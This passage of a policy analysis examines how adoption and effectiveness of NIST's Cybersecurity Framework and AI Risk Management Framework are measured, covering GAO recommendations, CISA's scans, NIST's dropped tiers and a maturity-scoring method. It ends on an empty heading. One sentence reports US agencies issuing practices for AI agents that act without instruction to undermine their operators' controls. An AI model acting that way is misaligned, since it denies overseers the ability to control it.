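GAO has since closed eight of its nine 2018 recommendations on determining adoption as implemented. Only the recommendation to the Treasury was still open in April 2026. GAO has also closed eight of its ten recommendations from 2020. Of the other two, the Treasury's is open and the Department of Energy's is partly addressed, because the department studied how companies apply the framework but had not reported improvements across the sector by July 2025.

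Some of the closures rest on thin evidence. GAO accepted the water and government facilities results described above, and the following evidence of improvement from the other agencies:

| Agency | Evidence that GAO accepted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Several requests for information; improvement still "unknown" in January 2025 | No result |
| Defense | Average improvement of 42% in security practices at companies that took an assessment more than once | Covers only companies that came back; measures practices |
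| Health and Human Services | Hospitals that answered a survey had adopted 70.7% of the framework | A single reading, so no change to measure |
| Homeland Security | Fewer known exploited vulnerabilities on organisations' networks, April 2022 to June 2023 | Covers only organisations enrolled in a scanning service |
| Transportation | A survey of how users valued the framework; the same fall in vulnerabilities within the sector | Opinions, plus the weakness above |

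GAO closed its two recommendations to the Department of Agriculture because the department had consulted its sector and now understood the limits of its data. That may be fair, since the department cannot force anyone to answer, but a reader who saw only the number of closed recommendations would think the government knows far more than it does. GAO had also recommended that NIST set time frames for its measurement work, and it closed that recommendation after NIST launched a website with measurement resources and published five case studies for small businesses. Energy officials had told GAO in 2021 that NIST's measurement programme offered guidance on managing risk but no way to measure adoption. In a later review of ransomware defences in four sectors, GAO again recommended that agencies determine adoption of cybersecurity practices.

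### CISA's performance goals and what its scans can see

The fall in vulnerabilities comes from the most promising later effort, by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS. In October 2022 CISA published a set of Cybersecurity Performance Goals, voluntary practices that give organisations of any size a baseline of protection. Each goal corresponds to a practice in NIST's framework, so progress on the goals can serve as indirect evidence about the framework.

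CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* are narrower than the framework's tiers and easier to check, but CISA does not certify that anyone has met them. According to the frequently asked questions about the goals, each organisation can use them to evaluate its own progress. CISA's data on adoption come from its Vulnerability Scanning service, which probes enrolled organisations' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and reports the findings to them. A known exploited vulnerability is a software flaw that attackers have already used somewhere, so leaving one exposed is an obvious risk.

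In January 2025 CISA (2025) reported on adoption of the goals among 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations enrolled between August 2022 and August 2024. It found that adopting the goals had the greatest impact in health care, water, communications and government services. In an earlier analysis, CISA followed nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022 and found positive trends on two of the goals. An advantage of the earlier design is that, if CISA tracked the same organisations throughout, newcomers with better or worse security could not shift the average.

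Scans of this kind avoid two of the problems with GAO's 12 interviews. Thousands of organisations take part, and an outsider measures each one in the same way, so none has to remember or judge how much it has improved. An exposed flaw is also more directly linked to harm than a written policy is.

But a scan detects only what an attacker could see from the internet. At the water company described earlier, CISA could detect that the remote-access software was out of date or that a public server was running an unsupported operating system, but not that the vendor's engineers shared one password, that the backups had never been tested, or that nobody had trained the control-room staff. A scan would also miss a break-in with a stolen password, so a company with a clean scan can still have a serious incident. Measuring losses requires incident reports or insurers' claims.

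A scan also cannot show why a flaw disappeared. Staff might have fixed it because of the goals or because CISA's scan alerted them to it, or the software might have updated itself. In effect, CISA infers adoption from the state of the systems, so an organisation can look like an adopter even if no one there has read the goals. The dates also make it harder to attribute improvements to the goals. The fall that DHS reported to GAO is measured from April 2022, six months before the goals existed, and the adoption report covers only about two months before their release, which is too short a period to establish the earlier trend. Enrolment is voluntary, so the results may not hold for organisations that never signed up. CISA noted that it has strong partnerships with the four sectors that had the best results, and those partnerships might explain the results just as well as the goals do.

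In 2021, health officials suggested a partial remedy to GAO, which was to ask organisations whether they use the framework before scanning them, and then repeat the scans. CISA could then compare users with non-users who receive the same alerts, which would rule out the alerts as the explanation for any difference between the groups. The comparison would still need to allow for possible differences in money and staff. The officials had discussed the idea with CISA but had no start date.

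In December 2025 CISA revised the goals. According to Channel Dive, the agency said that users had found some of the separate goals "confusing or underutilized", and goals for the financial sector were still to come. CISA's announcement, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), promises "measurable actions" and introduces a governance component covering accountability and the place of cybersecurity in daily operations. This brings the goals into line with version 2.0 of NIST's framework, but a scan from the internet cannot show whether an organisation has put anyone in charge of security.

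## How tiers were proposed for the NIST AI framework and left out

When NIST began designing the AI RMF in 2021, it borrowed the structure of its Cybersecurity Framework, including the tiers, as it had for its Privacy Framework. NIST had dropped the tiers by March 2022 and published version 1.0 without them in January 2023. It promised instead to develop ways of measuring whether the framework works, but it does not appear to have published any.

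### The 2021 concept paper

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* in December 2021, after a public request for information and a workshop. The paper proposed a Core, Profiles and Implementation Tiers, and described the tiers in a single sentence. The tiers would help people decide and communicate whether an organisation had the processes and resources it needed to manage its AI risks and achieve the results in its Profiles. These resources included engineering tools, infrastructure and engineers with AI expertise.

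NIST did not say how many AI tiers there would be or what would separate them. A cybersecurity tier describes how rigorous an organisation's practices are, while an AI tier would have described whether the organisation had enough resources to meet its own goals. A clinic that buys one model to read X-rays might need two specialists, and a company that trains its own models might need 200, yet both could have had sufficient resources. This approach would have suited a framework for organisations of every size, but it would have made tiers hard to compare, because an organisation could have improved its rating by choosing easier goals.

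NIST asked reviewers whether the proposed structure would enable users to manage AI risks appropriately, and gave them until January 25, 2022, to reply. It also encouraged organisations to evaluate the framework's performance periodically and share what they learned, but did not suggest a measure for them to use.

### What commenters said about the tiers

The initial draft of the framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), followed on March 17. In a note to reviewers, NIST said it had left out the tiers but might add them later "if stakeholders consider them to be a helpful feature", and it invited comments.

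In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, six researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) wrote that for many users the tiers "will not have great value". (Anthony Barrett is not the Barrett who spoke for NIST in 2017.) They presented this as their impression at the time and did not argue for it. They added that leaving the tiers out might avoid confusion with the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, which was then still a proposal.

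Under the EU law, a system that could do more harm falls into a higher risk tier and faces stricter rules, up to a ban, whereas a higher tier on a NIST scale would have meant better management. If a supplier described its hiring software as "high-tier", a customer could not tell whether the supplier managed the software carefully or whether European law treated it as dangerous.

Workday (2022), which sells finance and human-resources software, welcomed further details of the tiers, the Profiles and a planned practice guide because it wanted businesses to adopt the framework quickly. It did not say how the tiers should work, but it warned that audits of AI systems were still an "unproven tool" and asked NIST to make clear that a company's own staff could conduct them. It would presumably have preferred tiers that companies assign to themselves. Workday also said that software suppliers often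 cannot see how customers use their AI tools. A supplier's tier would therefore reveal little about customers' mistakes, such as using a tool for a job it was not designed for.

NIST released the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on August 18, 2022. It still had no tiers, and NIST no longer asked for comments on them. Adelin Travers, in *Comments on the 2nd draft of the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, nevertheless suggested adding a maturity model "à la CMMI" for Govern and the rest of the framework, to guide organisations as they improved. CMMI, or Capability Maturity Model Integration, is the successor to the Capability Maturity Model and keeps its ordered levels.

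In the same comments, Travers also wrote that any risk management framework should avoid the "compliance trap", in which compliance becomes the goal, and that NIST could word its own statement on this better. One paragraph of the draft seemed to imply that the AI RMF would become a compliance framework once laws had settled. A maturity model could create the same problem, because once a buyer asks for level 3, a supplier has a reason to pursue it whether or not doing so improves its products.

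Maturity models had come up before the concept paper. In September 2021, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) told NIST that examples of different models for AI risk management, perhaps by industry or business function, "may be helpful" to organisations building their risk processes from scratch. In 2017 the Chamber had opposed any pressure on companies to disclose their cybersecurity metrics, but the two positions are compatible because a company can pick a model from a list of examples without disclosing its score.

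### Tiers for organisations and tiers for systems

Other commenters wanted to rank AI systems by how much harm they could do. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) recruited seven reviewers for the concept paper. In *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*, Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues were unsure what NIST's own tiers were for and asked it to explain them, perhaps with case studies. They proposed "system integrity levels" instead. Systems that could endanger human life might be at the highest level, and systems in regulated areas such as hiring, credit and housing at the next. A system with a million customers would also need more safeguards than one with few.

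The ACM reviewers wanted NIST to set stricter standards at the higher levels for testing, records of where data came from, auditing decisions when someone suspects harm, and redress. They doubted that market forces would be enough, because organisations often buy AI to make decisions faster, and managing the risks to other people slows them down.

These proposals use the word "tier" or "level" for something quite different from what NIST had proposed:

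| | Tier of organisational rigour | Tier of system risk |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | An organisation's risk management | An AI system in a particular use |
| What a high rating means | Practices or resources are stronger | More is at stake if the system fails |
| How the rating changes | The organisation improves or neglects its practices | The organisation changes what the system does or whom it affects |
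| Examples | NIST's concept paper; Travers's maturity model | The ACM reviewers' integrity levels; the EU AI Act |

A system's risk tier does not measure progress. The hypothetical lender's loan-screening model would be at the second-highest integrity level however well the lender managed it, because it decides who gets credit. But the level can make a measure of progress more useful. The ACM reviewers suggested that organisations disclose which conditions for a system's level they had and had not met. Suppose the level for credit decisions had ten conditions and the loan-screening model met four of them, while the 13 internal tools met every condition for their much lower level. An average across all the systems would look excellent, but a report for each system would show the shortfall in the one most likely to harm customers.

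Levels based on stakes have weaknesses too. Baeza-Yates and colleagues noted that small effects can add up, such as when a media recommender polarises a person's beliefs over several years. No single recommendation endangers anyone, so a quick assessment might put the recommender at a low level. They did not say how to weigh severity against the number of people affected, for instance when comparing a hiring tool that screens 50 applicants with a recommender that has 50 million users.

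Industry groups also saw a need to separate high-risk uses from low-risk ones, but wanted organisations to have more freedom in doing so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce recommended a "risk triage" to decide which kind of process a use of AI requires. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, did not comment on the tiers, although NIST had invited comments on them. It asked instead for criteria to help organisations judge the risk of a particular use, and said NIST should not itself classify uses as "high-risk" (ITI, 2022).

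ITI also cautioned that measurements for some AI risks might not exist yet, and rightly noted that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high, though it does not make it low either. If the lender cannot tell whether its chatbot misleads customers, it has no basis for placing the chatbot at any level and should find out before choosing one.

The two kinds of tier could be used together, with the rigour required of a system depending on its risk. The lender's informal practices might be good enough for a tool that transcribes meetings but far too weak for the loan-screening model. Barrett and colleagues pointed to an impact scale in one of NIST's older guides to risk assessment, which includes criteria for a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society. They wanted NIST to discuss catastrophic risks from AI more clearly, but such a scale could also help in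 assigning levels to systems.

### Why NIST left the tiers out

NIST does not seem to have explained why it left tiers out. The note in the initial draft gives no reason, and the notes for reviewers in the second draft do not mention tiers. The short account of the framework's development in version 1.0 describes the workshops, the concept paper and the two drafts, but does not mention that NIST proposed tiers and then dropped them.

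The Berkeley researchers' letter cannot have caused NIST to leave out the tiers, because it is dated April 28, 2022, six weeks after the initial draft. It may have helped persuade NIST not to reverse the omission. The ACM reviewers were commenting on the earlier concept paper, so their doubts about the purpose of the tiers could have contributed to the decision.

Another possible reason is that NIST ran out of time. In the initial draft, it postponed work on Profiles and the section about effectiveness, and it had yet to publish the practice guide. The tiers had only a one-sentence description and needed much more work to become a usable scale. But NIST presented the other parts as future work, while it made the return of the tiers depend on whether people wanted them.

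A third possibility is that NIST feared people would use tiers as certificates. It wrote in the initial draft that nobody should use the framework "in any way to certify an AI system". A tier would have rated an organisation rather than a system, so the statement did not strictly exclude tiers. But in 2017 NIST had seen companies quickly come to suspect that a voluntary measure would turn into an audit.

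The six submissions described here cannot show how opinion divided among everyone who replied, so they do not settle whether stakeholders found the tiers helpful, which was NIST's own test. Workday mildly favoured the tiers, the Berkeley researchers were mildly against them, and Travers wanted a maturity model after NIST had stopped asking. NIST published the comments it received but apparently did not explain how it weighed them on this point.

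### What version 1.0 offers instead

An organisation can track its progress with version 1.0 by using profiles, which work much as they do in the Cybersecurity Framework. In the initial draft, NIST wrote that a profile may describe how an organisation manages AI risk "as is" and a "target" state. In version 1.0 these became the Current Profile and Target Profile, and NIST does not prescribe a template.

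Suppose the lender chooses 12 subcategories as the target for its loan-screening model and finds that it meets 5. A year later it meets 9, so the gap has shrunk from 7 to 3. This is more informative than moving from Tier 2 to Tier 3, because the profile shows which three subcategories still need work. But the lender sets its own target, and if its managers delete those three subcategories, the gap falls to zero without any further work. A comparison over time is therefore valid only if the target stays the same or the lender explains each change. Even then, the gap is mostly a process indicator.

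NIST also left it to organisations to judge whether the framework helps them. In the effectiveness section of version 1.0, it encouraged users to evaluate periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage AI risks. It said it would work with others to develop "metrics, methodologies, and goals" for evaluating effectiveness and share the results broadly.

The commitment in the companion Roadmap is looser. Under the item on effectiveness, NIST planned to develop methods to "capture, evaluate, and share insights" about how people use the framework. Such insights need not be measurements. For example, a bank could report that the framework improved discussions between its lawyers and engineers without reporting any effect on its customers. NIST also wrote that its part in the Roadmap would depend partly on resources, and that other organisations could carry out the activities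 independently.

Some other items in the Roadmap would help with measurement. NIST wanted case studies that cover resources, timeframes and effectiveness, which would at least show what using the framework requires. It also planned guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances. Without a tolerance, the lender cannot tell whether 12 harmful incidents in a year is too many.

### Whether anyone could measure the expected benefits

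The nine benefits that NIST expects users to gain are the closest version 1.0 comes to describing what success would look like. NIST attached no indicators to them, so the last column gives illustrative ones to help check whether the benefits could be measured.

| Expected benefit | Can an assessor check it as written? | A possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced processes for the four functions, with clearly documented outcomes | Partly; the documents can be inspected | Share of systems with current records for all four functions |
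| Improved awareness of trade-offs, for example between different qualities of a trustworthy system | No | Share of staff who spot the trade-off in a test case |
| Explicit processes for deciding whether a system should go ahead | Yes | Share of systems with a dated decision before launch |
| Established policies and procedures for improving accountability | Yes | Share of systems with a named person responsible |
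| Enhanced culture that prioritises identifying and managing risks | No | Share of staff warnings that managers answer within 30 days |
| Better sharing of information within and between organisations | No | Days from finding a fault to warning other users of the same model |
| Greater knowledge of context and downstream risks | No | Share of customers whose use of the system the developer has checked |
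| Strengthened engagement with interested parties | No | Number of design changes that followed a consultation |
| Augmented capacity to test and evaluate systems | No | Share of systems that staff tested in the past year |

Only two of the nine can be checked as they stand, because an explicit process or an established policy either exists or does not. The other seven use comparative words such as "enhanced", "better" and "greater". To test these, an organisation needs to take measurements before and after adopting the framework, using the same method both times. NIST specifies neither the measurements nor the method. An organisation that began using the framework in 2023 without recording its starting point can probably no longer make the comparison properly.

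The checkable benefits are also the easiest to satisfy on paper. The lender could hold a formal meeting before every launch and record a decision for all 20 systems. If every decision was to go ahead, the share of systems with a recorded decision would be 100% whether the systems were all sound or the meeting was a formality. A better test would compare the committee's predictions with what happened later. If the committee expected the chatbot to mislead one customer in 10,000 and it misled one in 500, the process was explicit but not very good.

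The indicators in the table have similar limits. The lender could increase the number of design changes after consultations by making trivial ones, and could test every system once a year with tests that none would ever fail. Developers may also be unable to collect some of the figures. Workday's remark that suppliers often cannot see how customers use their tools applies to the indicator for downstream risks.

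None of the nine benefits is a reduction in harm, though better testing and faster warnings could plausibly prevent harm. To show that they do, NIST would need incident data and a comparison group of similar organisations that do not use the framework. GAO's reviews of the Cybersecurity Framework found neither, although that framework had by then been in use for years.

### What NIST has published since 2023

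NIST has mostly expanded its guidance. Its web page for tracking releases, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists an online resource centre (March 2023) with examples of how organisations use the framework, a profile for generative AI (July 2024), and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure (April 2026). The generative AI profile suggests actions for managing risks specific to that technology, but it does not provide a scale for rating how well an organisation carries them out.

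In a related draft from December 2025, NIST proposed a priority from 1 to 3 for each subcategory of the Cybersecurity Framework as it applies to AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. These priorities help an organisation plan what to do first and do not rate its maturity. However, because the draft uses the structure of version 2.0 of that framework, an organisation could apply the framework's tiers to its AI security work. The tiers would then cover how it protects the loan-screening model from hackers, but not how it checks whether the model treats applicants fairly.

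NIST has also worked on evaluating AI systems themselves, another priority in the Roadmap. In August, it opened a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method, which organisations can use to build evaluations that suit their own objectives. If the lender ran the same evaluation of its loan-screening model every year, it could see whether the model was improving, which would be closer to measuring an outcome than assigning a tier would be. It would still have to work out whether the improvement came from its risk management or from buying a better model.

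A July 2026 NIST draft on documentation offers guidance and templates for what organisations publish about their AI systems. Common templates could make self-assessments easier to compare, because outsiders would find the same kind of information in the same place, though that information could still be false.

The recent work on incidents may matter more for measuring results. In 2022 ITI asked for a separate "Respond" function and a way to record and share good practice after incidents. NIST never added the function. But according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the three agencies have now issued ten voluntary practices to help developers of the most advanced models handle AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. The practices include detecting such behaviour, containing it and notifying the government.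 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, lists sharing information about incidents and collecting evidence as areas for future work. If developers shared such information, researchers would have some of the outcome data that the framework has lacked from the start.

None of these publications includes the promised metrics for the framework's own effectiveness. In July 2026, three and a half years after version 1.0, NIST's web page on effectiveness still described developing them as future work.

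NIST's website stated throughout the summer of 2026 that a revision of version 1.0 was in progress, but the agency does not appear to have released a draft by early December. In its notice, NIST specifies only the deletions the White House asked for in 2025 and does not mention tiers or metrics. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, so the new version may also have a different name.

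NIST planned in its Roadmap for its work on effectiveness to help inform revisions of version 1.0. It now seems to be revising the framework without having published any evaluation of whether the first version helped.

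## A scoring method built on the NIST AI framework

NIST published the AI RMF without tiers, but Dotan and colleagues have built a scale on top of it. Their questionnaire covers all the framework's subcategories, and they give rules for scoring the answers from 1 to 5. IEEE-USA, the US arm of the engineers' association IEEE, issued a 30-page version in July 2024, *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance*, with Carol Anderson as an additional author. The method can help a company find weak spots in its own practices. It is a poor basis for comparing companies, because small differences of judgement change the scores and nobody appears to have published a test of how often assessors agree.

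### The questionnaire

The paper reports 60 statements in nine topics, but its appendix lists 59. Each topic applies from a particular stage in a system's life onwards.

| Stage | Topics, with the number of statements listed |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | Mapping impacts (7), documenting requirements (3), culture (4) |
| Data collection and model building | Measuring risk (13), transparency (4), management plan (4), risk mitigation (14) |
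| Deployment | Pre-deployment checks (1), monitoring (9) |

An assessor scores a planned system on 14 statements and a deployed system on all 59, leaving out any that do not apply. Typical statements are that the company documents the legal requirements for a system, regularly evaluates privacy issues, and tracks and responds to incidents. The researchers added two of the statements themselves, to cover impacts and risks that NIST does not list.

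Assessors also choose how detailed the assessment will be. If all 20 of the hypothetical lender's systems were in use, it could score every statement for every system, which would take 1,180 scores, or score each of the nine topics once for the whole company. Many practitioners told Dotan and colleagues that they wanted the shorter version. But the lender could get a 3 either way, even though the shorter version is much less thorough.

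### From three ratings to one score

For each statement or topic, the assessor gives a rating of low, medium or high on three metrics. Coverage is how much of what NIST recommends the company does. A company that checks its systems for security faults but not for bias has lower coverage of "measuring risk" than one that checks for both. (The paper explains coverage only for whole topics, so it is less clear what the metric means for a single statement.)

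Robustness is how dependable the work is. It is high if staff do the work regularly, follow company-wide policy, have training and enough resources, adapt to change, and involve senior management and all the main departments. Dotan and colleagues derived robustness from NIST's tiers for cybersecurity and privacy. Input diversity is the range of people, inside and outside the company, whose views feed into the work. The AI RMF highlights input diversity, but the tiers do not.

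Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. Assessors do not have to add up the points, because the paper lists the score for each combination:

| Score | Points | Ratings, in any order | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Low-low-low | 1 |
| 2 | 4–5 | Medium-low-low, medium-medium-low, high-low-low | 9 |
| 3 | 6–7 | Medium-medium-medium, high-medium-low, high-medium-medium, high-high-low | 13 |
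| 4 | 8 | High-high-medium | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | High-high-high | 1 |

Of the 27 possible combinations, 22 give a score of 2 or 3. Real companies will not be spread evenly over the combinations, but a company can make a lot of progress in the middle of the scale without changing its score. Suppose the lender tests its loan-screening model for accuracy, bias and security but not for privacy or explainability, so its coverage is medium. Trained staff run the tests every quarter under a policy that the board approved, so robustness is high. Nobody has asked applicants or consumer groups what worries them, so input diversity is low. These ratings add up to six points, which gives a score of 3. The next year the lender adds the missing tests, which raises its coverage to high and its total to seven points, but its score is still 3.

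A small doubt about one rating can affect the score more than that year of work. If a second assessor thinks the testing team is short of time and rates the first year's robustness medium, the lender gets five points and a score of 2. Two assessors can differ by one step on one metric in 54 ways (three metrics, two steps on each, and nine combinations of the other two ratings), and the score changes in 30 of them. A two-step disagreement can change the score more. A company with high coverage and high robustness scores 3 if its input diversity is low and 5 if it is high.

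Assessors must give evidence and reasons for each score. They can cite company documents or their own knowledge of the company, and they should note whether they found no evidence of an activity or found evidence that the company does not do it. Both findings can lead to the same low score, although the first might only mean that the company publishes little. The written reasons are therefore more useful than the scores. Dotan and colleagues similarly write that numbers on their own "don't offer much information about the company".

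### The OpenAI and Duolingo example

Dotan and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI and Duolingo, covering one topic, "measuring risk". For OpenAI they used only *Our Approach to AI Safety*, a statement of about 1,200 words from April 2023. For Duolingo they used only the 18-page responsible AI standards for its English test, which some universities accept from applicants who are not native speakers.

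| Metric | OpenAI | Duolingo |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low: only performance and privacy from NIST's list, plus protecting children | High: everything except environmental impact and third-party issues such as copyright |
| Robustness | Low: almost no detail about regular practice | Medium: detailed goals and procedures, but little sign that staff follow them daily |
| Input diversity | Low: mentions learning from users, but not which users or what changed | Low: no direct consultation of test-takers or universities |
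| Score | 1 | 3 |

The ratings are reasonable, but some others would be too. An assessor might give Duolingo medium coverage because two of NIST's areas are missing, which would lower its score to 2. Another might give OpenAI medium input diversity because it described releasing systems to a "steadily broadening group of people" and learning from the results, which would raise its score to 2. With both changes, the two companies would have the same score.

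The scores also depend on the choice of documents. OpenAI's was a short public statement, while Duolingo's was meant to guide research and documentation for a single product. OpenAI's score did not include the 27-page framework for catastrophic risks it published in December 2023, though Dotan and colleagues acknowledged that the framework suggested plans for a high degree of robustness in that one area. They said that each score was based on one document, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's score of 1 would not know that.

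OpenAI reported in its statement that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, but this did not help its score. Dotan and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not explained how it measured inaccuracy, how much remained or how it would keep checking for it. The objection is fair because, without knowing the starting figure, customers can learn little from a 40% improvement about how often the system is wrong.

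The example also has a mistake in the last step of the appendix, which uses a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", presumably left over from an earlier version. Duolingo's 3 would be the second-best answer on that scale, but it is the middle one on the five-point scale.

### Equal averages, opposite problems

Once the statements have scores, an assessor can average them by function, which gives one figure each for Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Dotan and colleagues also allow averages by subject, such as fairness or privacy, which can expose a company that boasts about its security work and neglects everything else. A board or an investor might go further and average the four functions into a single number. Two invented firms show what that would hide:

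| Firm | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Start-up | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The insurer has policies, training and a committee but barely tests its systems. The start-up tests every release thoroughly, but only because one engineer insists on it, and the testing could stop if she leaves. Dotan and colleagues warn that a company with a high Govern score and low scores elsewhere may be engaged in ethics washing, which means using the appearance of ethical practice to cover for its absence. The mean of 2.5 would conceal that warning. (Since the scores are ordinal, the decimal is suspect anyway.)

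Averaging is nevertheless common. The *RAI Maturity Assessment Tool* from GSMA (2024), the trade body for mobile operators, takes the mean of 20 ratings to find an operator's maturity in responsible AI. But for each rating, an operator may claim a level only if it meets every criterion for that level and for all the levels below it.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) requires the whole organisation to pass the threshold on every indicator to reach a level. A comparable rule for the two firms would give each firm the lowest of its four scores. The insurer's policies could then no longer make up for its missing tests. But both firms would score 1 and a reader still could not tell them apart, so it is better to report all four scores.

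### Companies that act before they write policy

Dotan and colleagues set no order in which a company must improve, so the start-up's low Govern score does not mean that it began in the wrong place. They object that ladders which put written policy first suit large corporations. They are equally wary of an existing model that expects individual teams to start with local practices that later become company policy, which they think may fit a large corporation badly. On their own scale, the insurer could advance by making its staff carry out the policies it already has, and the start-up could advance by writing down what its engineer does.

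The evidence behind this argument is rather thin. Dotan and colleagues say research on small firms shows that the push for responsible innovation usually comes from the founder, but the two studies they cite are about food businesses and corporate sustainability, not AI. They also had direct feedback from one start-up. Paulk and colleagues also had a reason to insist on order in software, since measurements are hard to compare until projects follow a standard process. A bank that tests 20 systems in 20 different ways has to deal with that problem, though a start-up with one product can largely ignore it.

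The scoring rules are also less neutral than the argument implies. High robustness requires, among other things, that activities follow well-defined policies across the company and that all core departments take part. A start-up without written policies would probably get medium robustness at best. Even with high coverage and high input diversity, it would then score 4 instead of 5, or 3 if the assessor rated its robustness low. The method still favors companies with formal policies, though the penalty is milder than being stuck at the lowest level of a maturity ladder.

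*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes its five levels as "analytical categories rather than maturity stages". This avoids the need to justify their order. But if the levels are only categories, a company that moves from level 2 to level 3 cannot claim to have improved.

### The case for judging process

Dotan and colleagues deliberately do not score how fair or safe a company's systems are, both because NIST made the same choice and because ideas such as fairness depend heavily on context. They want organisations to decide for themselves how to interpret and measure these ideas.

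The lender's loan-screening model shows the difficulty. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay a loan. A perfect model approves exactly those 130 people. It is fair by one common definition, because it rejects no creditworthy applicant from either group, but unfair by another, because it approves 80% of one group and 50% of the other. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to turn away people who would repay or lend to people who would not. A scoring method that rated results would have to pick one of these definitions for everybody.

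Scoring companies on results can also leave out harms that are hard to measure. According to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), advocates who asked why the bias audits required by a 2021 local law did not cover disability were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. With a process questionnaire, an evaluator can at least ask whether a company has looked for such a harm and written down what it found.

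These are good reasons not to rely on a single measure of fairness, but weaker reasons for leaving results out altogether. Some results need little interpretation, such as the number of customers who lost money because a chatbot misstated a fee. A company that may choose its own definition of fairness can also pick one on which it already does well. Dotan and colleagues accept that their choice "creates opportunities for ethics washing". They add that, by Goodhart's law, companies may find ways to look mature on the model while still doing a lot of harm.

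### Whether a voluntary basis prevents gaming

They first reply that companies can also game direct measures of harm. This is true, since the lender could reduce its recorded incidents by closing its complaints line. But the customers would still have lost their money, and some would tell a regulator or a newspaper. When a company writes a policy and ignores it, there are no harmed customers to report it, at least until something goes wrong.

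The second reply is that the model rests on a voluntary framework, so companies feel less pressure to comply and have less reason to game their scores. This argument has some merit when a company uses the score privately. At an undated *Responsible AI Governance Workshop*, participants used a method based on the model to assess a fictional airline's chatbot and then a product of their own or one from a supplier. The organisers gave prizes for clear, detailed reasoning and said the scores would not affect who won, so participants had no reason to inflate them.

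The reply largely fails once outsiders act on the scores. All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that helped run a trial of the model, says in its *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024) that external use, for example by investors, buyers or consumers, should inform decisions about a company and its products. A supplier that could lose a contract over a score of 2 has a strong incentive to get its score up to 3, even if no law is involved. The cybersecurity tiers were voluntary too, yet participants in one session of NIST's 2017 workshop expected most buyers to refuse suppliers below Tier 3.

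Companies mostly engage in ethics washing to protect their reputations, which they care about with or without a law. Requiring evidence is a better safeguard than keeping the framework voluntary, because assessors must point to something others can check. However, a company can still write a document just to satisfy the assessor.

Other researchers have tried to include ethics washing as a level on the scale. In *The Moral Check* (2026), level 2, "Cosmetic Compliance", describes companies that publish principles for marketing and legal defence without enforcing them. Its baseline requires organisations to show auditable evidence and reach level 4 before they deploy AI in high-consequence settings. The paper claims this "permanently terminates performative self-assessment". That is hard to believe, because a company that cannot deploy its product below level 4 has a stronger reason to game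 the assessment than one that merely wants to look good.

### Rival models

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest academic exercise of this kind so far, with a survey of 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions. Like Dotan and colleagues, Reuel and colleagues average scores across many items. But they explain in the 2024 preprint of the same title that they asked about safeguards only for the risks each respondent had already identified as relevant.

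Averaging scores over only the risks a company recognises could favour companies that overlook risks. For example, two firms might have identical AI systems. The first recognises two risks and scores 4 on its safeguards for each, averaging 4. The second has the same two safeguards but also recognises three more risks, on which it scores 2, 2 and 1, so its average is 2.6. The second firm is managing its risks at least as well and knows more about them. Dotan and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their list of activities comes from NIST rather than the company.

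*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) addresses paper compliance more directly. It rates a single released version of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, rather than a company. The assessment covers 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can go on without limit, and records the strength of the evidence separately from the rating. An agent can earn one or two "stripes" from documentation and code, but it can earn three to seven only if its developers demonstrate the safety behaviours in actual runs. When Naik and colleagues applied this method to 30 public agents using only code and documents, none could earn more than two stripes. The insurer in the earlier example, with its excellent policies, would have met a similar limit.

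None of these scores has a demonstrated link to less harm. Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated their levels, and they revised the rules after seeing the first results. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), which covers AI tools that employees bring to work, describes its maturity model as "directional and parameterized rather than empirical". *The CASE Framework* (2026), another model for AI agents, with five levels and 12 domains, links higher maturity to fewer incidents, but the evidence is a simulation.

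Simulations are weak evidence that a maturity model works, because researchers decide in advance how governance affects the simulated organisation. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* reports a simulation in which organisations using the paper's own governance scheme reached level 2 in about a fifth of runs, while those using either of two simpler schemes never did. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the maturity model can distinguish good governance from bad. But it also explains that each simpler scheme was bound to fail certain indicators, so the result followed largely from the simulation's design.

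### How often assessors agree

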